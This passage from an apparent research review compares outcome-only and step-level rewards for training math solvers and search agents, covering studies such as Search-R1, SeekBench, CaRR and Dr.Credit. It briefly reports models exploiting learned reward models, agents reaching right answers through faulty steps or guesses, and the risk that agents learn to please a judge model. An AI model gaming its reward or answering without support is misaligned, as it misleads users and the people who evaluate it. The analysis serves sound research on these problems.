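The best-known comparisons of outcome and step feedback use mathematics problems, and they mix two uses of feedback. One is to build a *reward model*, a separate model that scores solutions, and then generate many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one. The other is to train the model that writes the solutions. A reward model that is good at choosing among finished solutions may still provide poor feedback for training the model that writes them.

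*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both uses with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another on human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The second used 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. For each test problem, the system generated 96 solutions and chose one.

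| How the solver learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
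| Imitation, then trained with the answer-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then trained with the step-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The type of feedback made little difference to the number of wrong answers, whether it was used for choosing or for training, but it made more difference to the reasoning. The model reinforced only for right answers often reached them through faulty steps. Imitating human solutions, a form of process feedback, made this less common. The estimates of faulty steps are rough because they come from human ratings of 200 problems per model. The 3.4% figure ranges from 0%, if both raters had to find a mistake, to 6.8%, if one was enough.

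The two reward models performed similarly partly because the answer-trained one had learned to recognise bad steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. It has a model reason about a solution, label each step and predict whether the answer is right, but rewards only the prediction. The model's step checking should improve when valid steps determine the answer and the model cannot predict whether the answer is right without checking them. These conditions are plausible for arithmetic but don't hold in the fraud example, where an agent that reads nothing is right 90% of the time.

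*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a much larger advantage for step feedback on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. OpenAI's labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the step labels added only the mistake's location. When a reward model trained on these labels chose among many solutions to each problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote.

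The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. A large step-trained model supplied the labels instead of people. Step labels gave better results than answer labels at every dataset size. Answer labels worked better when the large model assigned them than when they came from checking the final answer, because that check approves solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On 234 recent math and science exam questions, the large step-trained model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

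These results concern choosing among answers. Lightman and colleagues kept the solution-writing model fixed and left reinforcement learning for later work. Their results are strong evidence that step labels produce a model that is better at judging solutions, but they don't show that using it in training would produce a model that is better at writing them.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went back to outcomes

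DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels would not scale. The model being trained found ways to exploit the learned reward model, and retraining the reward model took more computing and complicated the process. The researchers still considered such reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

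R1's success made outcome-only training popular, but it did not come from a controlled comparison with a good system of step rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* contrasts R1 with OpenAI's reasoning models, which it says probably also used step-level reward models, but OpenAI has not published how it trained them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off in similar terms to R1's developers. A check on the final answer is hard to cheat if the checker is sound, but it gives no direct information about the steps. A learned step-level reward model gives that information but can be biased, badly calibrated or exploitable.

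Several of these objections apply specifically to learned reward models. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) instead derives step feedback from changes in the solver's probability estimates as it works. Its average accuracy on mathematics was higher than that of GRPO with outcome rewards. It also beat a learned step-level reward model in the same training setup, with solvers of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The solutions were up to 34% shorter, which is welcome in mathematics but could mean less thorough investigation in a research agent.

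In the most direct comparison from 2026, a small study titled *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the proportion of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference.

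| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

The ten-point advantage for process rewards is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. But the results don't include repeated training runs, and the dip at a weight of 0.1 could mean that scores vary by several points between runs by chance. The process reward also used more information, since it needed a reference for every calculation as well as the answer.

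The step-level reward may not have solved the credit-assignment problem either. It is defined as a single proportion for the whole attempt, so a solution with nine right steps out of ten earns 0.9 whichever step was wrong. It does give partial credit, however. Palandye and colleagues sampled five attempts per problem, and if the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time. An outcome reward would then give every attempt the same score, while partial credit can still rank them.

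The process-trained model was more accurate, but on a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model, and they strayed further from the reference length. According to the paper's abstract, process rewards improve both measures, but only the mixture with a weight of 0.9 on process did so, with 60% of its solutions well formed. Rewarding each calculation separately may have encouraged solutions whose parts were right but didn't fit together.

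*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested several kinds of logical reasoning, including abduction, inferring a likely cause from what one observes. Abduction is closer than school arithmetic to investigating a company. Training on outcomes alone made the model worse at abduction than it had been before reinforcement learning, with both data mixes tested. Giving 20% of the reward's weight to matching a reference line of reasoning reversed the loss. Palandye and colleagues had found that giving process a small share of the reward hurt performance, but they added the two rewards together, whereas this reward made credit for the reasoning depend on the answer.

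## Do search agents trained only on final answers look hard enough?

A search agent has to find the information it needs, whereas a maths or logic problem already contains it. An outcome-only reward gives the same score to a correct answer based on ten documents as to a lucky guess. Training on this reward still makes agents search more than they did before, though often not enough to support their answers.

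### The standard recipe

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions, which covers general facts, and HotpotQA. The model could reason, search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, read three passages and repeat these steps until it answered or reached an action limit. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt explicitly allowed any number of searches.

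The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% accuracy on seven question sets, five of which it had not trained on. An untrained model of the same size got 30.4% with passages from a single search and 18.1% without any. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy to 32.5%, from 27.0% with a single search. The larger model's lowest score was 19.6% on MuSiQue, where each question chains several facts together.

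A trajectory contains retrieved passages as well as the model's own words, and Jin and colleagues applied the reward only to the model's words. When they applied it to the retrieved text too, average accuracy fell substantially, to 34.3%.

The larger model's attempts became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words. They then became longer as it searched more often, and its reward rose too. It received no direct reward for searching, but searching led to right answers often enough for training to reinforce it.

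### How much more do they search?

*CuSearch* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the average number of searches per attempt during training in two settings. In ZeroSearch, where a language model writes the search results, the average kept rising. In Search-R1, it rose only from about 1.0 to 1.3, then settled near 1.2. The reward gave 80% of its weight to the answer's word overlap with the reference and 20% to correct formatting. An attempt can earn the formatting score with one search or five, so the answer score probably caused the increase.

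An average of 1.2 searches per attempt is low. If every attempt made at least one search, at most one in five made a second, although questions like HotpotQA's require facts from two documents. A single search can sometimes return both. The fixed collection also tends to return the same passages for similar queries, which makes a second search less useful.

This reward does not penalise searching, so a low average number of searches could mean that further searches rarely help, or that the model has not learned to make helpful ones. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. At each training step they generated 192 attempts but trained on only 96, chosen by number of searches. At first they favoured attempts with one search, then attempts with more searches as longer attempts became common.

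In the Search-R1 setting, favouring attempts with more searches during training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 39.0% to 47.1%. Favouring the attempts with the fewest searches lowered it to 20.5%. The reward formula was the same throughout, so ordinary outcome-only training had missed behaviour that would have scored higher. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from the learning process rather than the reward. The model may have improved by writing better queries as well as more of them, since longer attempts give it more practice.

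### Answering before the evidence is there

SeekBench, a benchmark introduced in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), measures whether an agent had found what it needed when it answered, which a count of searches does not show. Three experts labelled the steps in 190 trajectories, and the researchers used those labels to check a language-model judge. The judge then labelled 28,493 trajectories on seven sets of questions. It counted the evidence as good if the search results were clear and seemed to contain the answer to the query.

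Shao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. Search-R1 and the agent from *ReSearch* (2025), which learned to reason and search without worked examples, are known to have learned from final answers. Shao and colleagues do not describe the rewards used for the other two agents.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered | Answer score (word overlap, out of 100) |
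|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 33.5 |
| Base model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.0 |
| Search-R1 (outcome-trained) | 22.6% | 18.7% | 39.3 |
| ReSearch (outcome-trained) | 40.6% | 4.7% | 38.3 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 36.0 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 39.8 |

All four trained agents answered without good evidence less often than the base model did, and together they did so in 35.3% of trajectories. An outcome-only reward can discourage unsupported answers because they are usually wrong. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had none. Search-R1 was the most cautious, but in nearly a fifth of its trajectories it found good evidence and never gave an answer.

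In an appendix, Shao and colleagues also write that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. This is hard to reconcile with the 35.3% in their main results, and they do not explain the difference. The higher figure may cover only some of the trajectories. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because it is clearly defined.

Even the lower figure could understate the problem on questions with several parts, because the judge saw each search query and its results but not the original question. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. An agent could search "Who directed this film?", find a page naming the director, and then guess the birthplace. The judge would not count this as answering too early, because the page is good evidence for the query.

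SeekBench also excludes questions that agents could answer without searching. This makes it a better test of investigation, but it leaves out the questions on which an outcome-only reward gives agents the least incentive to investigate.

One SeekBench metric is the share of reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports. The base model with examples in its prompt scored highest, at 27%, while Search-R1 scored 8%. These scores are harder to interpret because the judge had to mark a step as unsupported if it contained a plan but no factual claim. An agent that writes out its search plans would therefore score worse than one that just restates what it has read.

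### Right answers from memory

Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions as Search-R1, but without a search tool. It answered 29.7% of the Natural Questions test correctly, compared with 48.0% for Search-R1, so memory could account for as much as three fifths of Search-R1's right answers on that test. When a model already knows an answer, the reward does not favour searching, just as it did not favour careful reading when the company was honest.

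*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that larger, general-purpose models rely heavily on memory. These models are not known to have been trained only on final answers, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test thoroughness than for judging the effects of that training. The main test used BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. With no tools and four tries per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and access to search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower without tools, at 20.4%, but gained 49.4 points from searching.

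The researchers then had six models search a collection from which they had removed every document supporting the answer. All six did worse than they had without tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses and search without clear direction when they can't. As evidence, they report that more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result.

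Neither finding settles whether these agents look hard enough. A good investigator also forms hypotheses and searches for evidence about them. And an agent could score low in the blocked test because it declines to give an answer it can't support, which many of the people an agent works for would prefer to a lucky guess.

A stronger test uses questions whose answers no model could remember. The *LiveBrowseComp* benchmark has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. Scores on older questions had evidently overstated how well the agents could find information.

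### Questions with shortcuts

Even when a model doesn't know the answer, a question may be easier than it looks. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe four kinds of shortcut in questions written to train search agents:

- One document may confirm several clues at once.
- A single clue may be enough to identify the answer.
- A name, number or quotation in the question may lead straight to a document that the agent was meant to reach through several steps.
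- The model may recognise the answer from the clues before it finds any evidence.

An outcome-only reward gives full credit to all of these. Counting searches may not reveal them either, because an agent can find the answer early and keep searching. On one existing set of training questions, successful attempts used an average of 50.2 searches and page visits, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. In a fifth of those attempts, the agent named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved document.

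Deng and colleagues wrote questions that are harder to answer by shortcut. They chose obscure subjects, spread the clues over different sources and replaced exact details with vaguer ones, so that "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". They then had a strong agent attempt each question and revised those it solved too easily. When they removed these protections one after another, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and its average number of retrieval calls fell from 92.3 to 30.7.

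They also compared training sets of 3,000 trajectories each. A model trained on existing questions averaging 30 retrieval calls scored 55.7% on BrowseComp, and one trained on existing questions averaging 100 calls scored 60.7%. A model trained on their own questions, also averaging 100 calls, scored 63.9%. The answer first appeared after an average of 18.9 rounds in their set, compared with 10.7 in the existing set of the same average length. Longer trajectories helped, and trajectories of the same length helped more when the search was necessary.

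These models learned by imitating a stronger model's trajectories, so the comparison does not show how a reward would work on the same questions. But it suggests that agents could learn to search harder under an unchanged outcome-only reward if they trained on questions they can rarely answer correctly without a thorough search.

### Is more searching better?

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) compared six models with public weights, giving each the same search tool to answer 830 questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question and which contained enough to work out the answer. The comparison does not cover how the models were trained, so it concerns the value of searching and not the effect of any particular reward.

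| Model | Right answers | Answer-bearing documents found | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Of the six models, the most accurate searched the least and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with the share of relevant documents found within the first 25 searches. Six models are too few to rely much on that number, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models on the same question. Models were usually right when they found a document containing the answer and almost never right when they found none.

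Successful attempts tended to find their evidence early and stop soon afterwards, while failed ones went on much longer and found little more. The extra searches didn't necessarily cause the failures. An agent has reason to keep searching until it finds the answer, so hard questions produce long searches.

Some late searches were also worthwhile. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved at most 86% to 92% of each model's right answers. The other 8% to 14% came from attempts that first found a document containing the answer after the twentieth search. A fixed limit would save a lot of computing but lose right answers to the questions that required the most persistence.

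More searching cannot help an agent that has already found the evidence and misread it. For five of the six models, between 52% and 64% of errors came from attempts that never found a document containing the answer. In the remaining errors, the agent had found at least one such document and still failed. *LiveBrowseComp* reports even worse use of evidence, with GLM 5.1 using only 24.7% of supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it. Yet GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly in Liu and colleagues' study, which drew on the same benchmark. Some of the unused evidence was probably redundant, since each question had about six relevant documents.

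### Stopping too late

A thorough agent also has to recognise when a source is no longer worth searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some cases the tool failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three bad results. Agents had eight actions to answer each question.

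Zhang and colleagues included Search-R1 in their study. When every search failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions but kept searching until its budget ran out on 45%. To test whether it was responding to the failures or only to the number of steps it had taken, they compared its decisions at the same step after longer and shorter runs of failure. An agent that learns from the failures should be more likely to stop after a longer run. Search-R1 was no more likely to stop (the difference was −3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to +1).

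This behaviour doesn't contradict Li and Libgober's theory, which assumes that the agent knows its deadline and that effort lowers its payoff. Search-R1's training reward subtracted nothing for searching, and its prompt set no limit on searches, so training gave it little incentive to learn when to give up on a source.

The other six agents were Claude, Qwen and Llama models, and Zhang and colleagues did not select them for having been trained on final answers. When asked separately, these models judged a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept using it. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions, but it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. Similar behaviour could explain why *LiveBrowseComp*'s agents did worse with a search tool that couldn't help them than with no tool.

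Another test came closer to the theory's conditions. The prompt stated the deadline and set a penalty of 0.05 for each call, against a reward of 1 for a right answer. Under these terms, an agent that expects nothing more from a source should answer at once instead of using its remaining calls. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still waited until the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but its decision to stop did not depend on the evidence. None of these models had trained with that penalty, so the test shows only how they respond to instructions about penalties.

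A simple external rule worked better. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the software running it allowed it only to answer. This raised average success from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 40.3% to 42.7% for Search-R1. Such a rule needs adjusting to the source, because it can cut off a search just before the tool recovers.

### Stopping too soon

Other agents stop searching too early. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked seven coding agents, including Claude and GPT models, to update software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it had edited the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date.

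In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) studied the same fault in simulated online shops. They mostly tested commercial models, whose training rewards are undisclosed. Each task had exactly one best product, and the researchers could turn on common sales tactics such as sponsored listings, biased rankings and late fees. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without these tactics and 17.3% with them.

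In the largest shop, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of attempts when the tactics were off. When they were on, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product without going past the first page. Stopping after a few good options works well enough when the shop lists products fairly, so it was hard to tell from the 90% success rate that the agent would stop so early when the shop had buried the best one.

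Agents can also stop before checking a fact that matters. When the only tactic used was revealing the full price late, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, each time choosing the one whose listed price was misleadingly low.

Li and colleagues then required the agent to fix the user's criteria before browsing and verify its choice before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the largest shop from zero to 80%, so the model could already search far more thoroughly than it had been doing. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% on an easier set of tasks under the same requirements, and 22.9% after further training on examples of the procedure.

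## Which rewards for intermediate steps have improved search agents?

Shen and colleagues changed only which attempts Search-R1 trained on, and found that outcome-only training can fail to teach search habits that would have earned a higher reward. Rewarding individual steps is a more direct way to teach those habits. Several such rewards have made agents more accurate than a closely matched outcome-only agent, typically by two to eight percentage points. Some of these agents investigate more than their outcome-only counterparts and others investigate less, depending on which steps are rewarded.

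### Simulated endings

ReasonRAG, the method Zhang and colleagues present in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, scores each step by simulating continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer, with less credit for longer attempts. Suppose one query leads to a right answer in three of four continuations, each four steps long, and another leads to a right answer in all four, each eight steps long. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first query scores 0.49 and the second 0.43, so training favours the first, which is quicker but less reliable.

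The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned from steps generated by a stronger model, GPT-4o. A tree search extended GPT-4o's most promising partial attempts and produced 13,289 pairs of alternative next steps for 4,603 questions. Training then made the higher-valued step in each pair more likely relative to the other.

ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact matches across five question sets, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1, which had trained on 90,000 questions. This is weak evidence for step rewards, because ReasonRAG also differs from Search-R1 in its training algorithm, its source of attempts and its penalty for long searches. Zhang and colleagues also ran a closer comparison that kept the model and search procedure the same.

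| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps | 23.9% |
| Outcome-only, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome-only, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Step preferences, 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

Imitating GPT-4o barely helped, so most of ReasonRAG's gain must have come from comparing better steps with worse ones. The outcome-only run on 5,000 questions may have ended before the model had learned much, since doubling the number of questions added almost 11 points, while using Search-R1's 90,000 added less than one more. Training on step preferences beat the 10,000-question outcome-only run by 2.5 points.

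The trained agent's accuracy rose with more retrievals, levelling off after two or three on single-fact questions and after three to five on questions that combine several facts. Before training, extra retrievals reliably helped only on single-fact questions.

A later test did not reproduce ReasonRAG's lead over Search-R1. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both under common settings, using released models where possible. ReasonRAG averaged 34.9 and Search-R1 averaged 42.1 on F1, which scores word overlap with the reference answer out of 100. Search-R1 led on all four question sets that the two papers share, reversing the earlier order on each.

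### A rise in answerability

OASES asks the model after each search to answer the original question from the material gathered so far. It scores this provisional answer against the reference just as it scores the final one. If γ_t is the score after search t, and γ_0 is the score before any search, then search t earns

0.5 × (γ_t − γ_{t−1}).

Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, so the model must find both the director's name and the birthplace before it can answer. The first search earns no reward and the second earns 0.5, but the first can still get some credit because OASES trains with the older method, in which a second network predicts later rewards.

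Over T searches, these rewards add up to 0.5 × (γ_T − γ_0). A query that makes the question less answerable does not lower the total if the agent later recovers. Potential-based shaping would subtract the remaining potential at the end, but OASES does not. An agent that gathers enough evidence but writes a wrong answer can therefore keep a reward of up to 0.5.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, OASES averaged an F1 of 50.0 on five question sets, compared with 45.9 for R1-Searcher, the best rival method. Much of the lead comes from features of the training setup other than OASES's two additions. On HotpotQA, for example, OASES scored 60.6 with the additions and 58.4 without them, while Search-R1 scored 51.2.

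The two additions are the step reward and training the model to write better provisional answers by rewarding each answer by its own score. The averages below cover HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

| | No training on provisional answers | Training on provisional answers |
|---|---|---|
| No step reward | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Step reward | 47.5 | 50.3 |

Neither addition helped on its own, but together they added 1.9 points. A model trained only to search may answer poorly from incomplete evidence, which would make its provisional answers a weak measure of whether a search was useful. The combined gain is uncertain because the full method scores 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA in this comparison but 58.1 in the main results. Using the lower score reduces the gain to 1.4 points.

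Using a stronger model to write the provisional answers did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4o and fixed Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the averages ranged from 47.8 to 48.1. Step rewards from these four models or from the untrained searcher itself did worse than no step reward in 12 of 15 comparisons across the three question sets.

### Evidence that supports each link

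A provisional answer can be right by luck, and OASES's reward doesn't require the agent to show its evidence. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) introduce CaRR, which rewards the evidence directly. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements about the things the agent has to identify. The question about the film director would become "E1 directed the film" and "E1 was born in E0", where E0 is the answer.

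After the agent answers, a judge model checks each statement in three stages. The final response must name everything the statement refers to, the pages it cites must support the statement, and a chain of other supported statements must connect it to the answer. An agent that guesses the birthplace without naming the director gets no credit for either statement. If s is the share of statements that pass, the total reward is

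correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × s / highest s in the group),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A right answer with half as many supported statements as the best attempt therefore earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

The outcome-only and CaRR training runs were fairly well matched. Both started from the same model, which had already learned from worked examples, and trained on the same 2,234 questions for the same number of passes. CaRR gets extra information from the judge but doesn't need reference answers for the intermediate links. In a manual check of ten trajectories, the judge was correct on 97.7% of the identified names and 95.1% of the supported statements.

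Zhang and colleagues tested models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on four sets of difficult search questions. With the 64,000-token context limit used in training, CaRR beat outcome-only training by an average of 5.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger. With twice as much context, its advantage grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points.

Outcome-only training improved every score at the shorter limit, but at the longer limit it left four of the eight scores below the starting model's. For instance, the larger model scored 20.5% on BrowseComp before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after outcome-only training and 24.8% after CaRR. Outcome-only training seems to have taught the agent to answer quickly in a limited space, which hurt it when it had room to check more.

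The number of tool calls moved in the same direction. Early in training, it fell under both rewards as the agents learned not to run out of context. It then kept rising under CaRR, but rose only slightly under the outcome-only reward before falling again.

The next table shows how the larger model's answers changed on BrowseComp questions that every version answered correctly. These questions contained 10.1 statements on average.

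| Average per question | Starting model | Outcome-only | CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements with everything named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Of these, supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Of these, connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Outcome-only training increased the number of statements the agent filled in without support, from 1.8 to 2.2, while CaRR reduced it to 1.6. CaRR's reward used the same criteria, so some improvement on them was likely, even though the questions were new. After CaRR, the agent could still show a complete chain of evidence for only about half of what a question required.

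### Criteria for good searching

CaRR's statements describe what the agent must find for one question. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a rubric of general search habits while the agent trains. It takes the attempts with the best, second-best and worst answers to a question and asks an outside model, Qwen3-Plus, what the best one did differently. It keeps a suggested criterion only if attempts differ on it and those that satisfy it tend to have better answers.

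Once there are enough suggestions, the outside model merges them into criteria that apply to any question. One of the most used criteria is about stopping once the evidence is sufficient and cross-checked. ARBOR also drops a criterion when it no longer distinguishes between attempts or correlates with correct answers, which can happen as the agent improves.

At any time, two criteria are active. The outside model compares selected pairs of attempts on each, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An attempt's reward is then

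answer's F1 (from 0 to 1) + 0.1 × (process score − group's average process score).

An attempt that wins all its comparisons gains about 0.05, and ARBOR shrinks the adjustment for attempts below the average.

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model and compared ARBOR with GRPO on the outcome reward alone.

| Model size | Judged accuracy, outcome-only | Judged accuracy, ARBOR | Gain in exact match |
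|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.6% | 59.6% | 1.8 points |
| 8 billion | 56.9% | 61.1% | 2.0 points |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 62.8% | 1.5 points |

Qwen3-Plus supplied the process scores and also judged accuracy, so the agent could have learned to write answers that this model rates too highly. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed the same trend. The gains in exact match are smaller, but they are the safest estimate of the improvement because they don't depend on a judge.

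ARBOR can also learn from groups of attempts whose answers all score the same, which give outcome-only GRPO no signal. These made up 41% to 48% of all groups, and most of them contained only right answers. Adding process scores cut the share of groups without a signal to between 23% and 33%. The added signal isn't necessarily reliable, though. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, a reward difference of 0.05 in a group whose answers score the same can have as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer elsewhere. The low weight of 0.1 therefore does little to limit the effect of a bad criterion in these groups.

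### Credit for new evidence

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison for longer research reports. Its agent searches the web, opens pages and writes a cited report, which a judge model scores against a rubric for that question. The same rubric is used to grade the steps. Opening a page earns 0.5 for each criterion on which the page adds valuable new evidence, 0.2 for each on which it adds partial new support, and nothing for repeating what earlier pages established. A page that adds valuable new evidence on one criterion and partial new support on two others earns 0.9.

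A search earns the credit of the pages it led the agent to open, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by a search snippet whose page the agent never opened. Credit for any step stops at 1. The trainer then standardises the credits over all research steps in the eight attempts at a question, and each step receives

standardised report score + standardised step credit.

Suppose half the steps in a group earn 0.6 and half earn nothing. The second term then gives the useful steps +1 and the others −1. A search that finds nothing new therefore counts against the agent even if the report is excellent. This pushes the agent to find evidence quickly and to stop when new evidence becomes scarce.

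Zhu and colleagues compared Dr.Credit with an outcome-only version that used the same starting model, 7,149 training questions, report reward and number of training steps. The process reward added only the judge's grading, at about 29 calls per attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7 out of 100 with Dr.Credit and 58.2 without it, gaining between 2.9 and 4.4 points on each of four benchmarks. Models other than the training judge graded three of those benchmarks, so the gain isn't limited to the training judge's scores. This design isolates the effect of the process reward much better than ReasonRAG's comparison with Search-R1.

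Unlike CaRR, Dr.Credit made its agent search less. The average attempt fell from 13.2 turns in the first 40 training steps to 7.8 in the last 40. On 128 test questions, the Dr.Credit agent opened pages 365 times, compared with 668 for the outcome-only agent. Shorter attempts also reduced total training time by 15%, despite the extra grading.

The agent collected nearly as much relevant evidence in these shorter investigations. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, it had gathered 2.94 units after six research steps. The outcome-only agent had 2.83 after eight and moved slightly ahead only at twelve. With a limit of eight steps, Dr.Credit's reports scored 67.7 on the rubric, higher than the outcome-only agent's best score of 66.4 with a limit of twelve.

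That evidence scale uses the same judge and grading scheme as Dr.Credit's training reward, which probably favours Dr.Credit. A rubric also lists only what its author expected a good report to cover. An agent that opens half as many pages has fewer chances to find something important that the rubric omits, and neither the reward nor the evaluation would reflect the loss.

### Learning from how people search

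Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, study agents that search inside large images by zooming in on one region after another. They recorded the mouse movements of people answering 1,104 questions about such images and turned each recording into a summary of where the person looked and what they found. During training, a judge model uses that summary as a reference when it scores the agent's search on five qualities, including whether the agent saw enough to support its answer. The reward is

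correct × weighted average of the five scores,

so a wrong answer earns nothing and a right one earns more if the search was good. The agent itself never sees the human summaries.

The models first learned to use the zoom tool by imitating examples. They then trained with either HaPRL or a reward for the answer alone. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions.

| Model | Original | After imitation | Then outcome-only | Then HaPRL |
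|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.1% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 35.6% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.2% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.1% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

After outcome-only training, Qwen3-VL-4B still scored 6.1 points below the original model. The imitation stage had caused the drop, and outcome-only training recovered less than a third of it. One of the other three models also ended slightly below its original score. The original models answered after a single look at the whole image, so these results partly show that learning to zoom can lower accuracy overall unless the agent also learns where to zoom.

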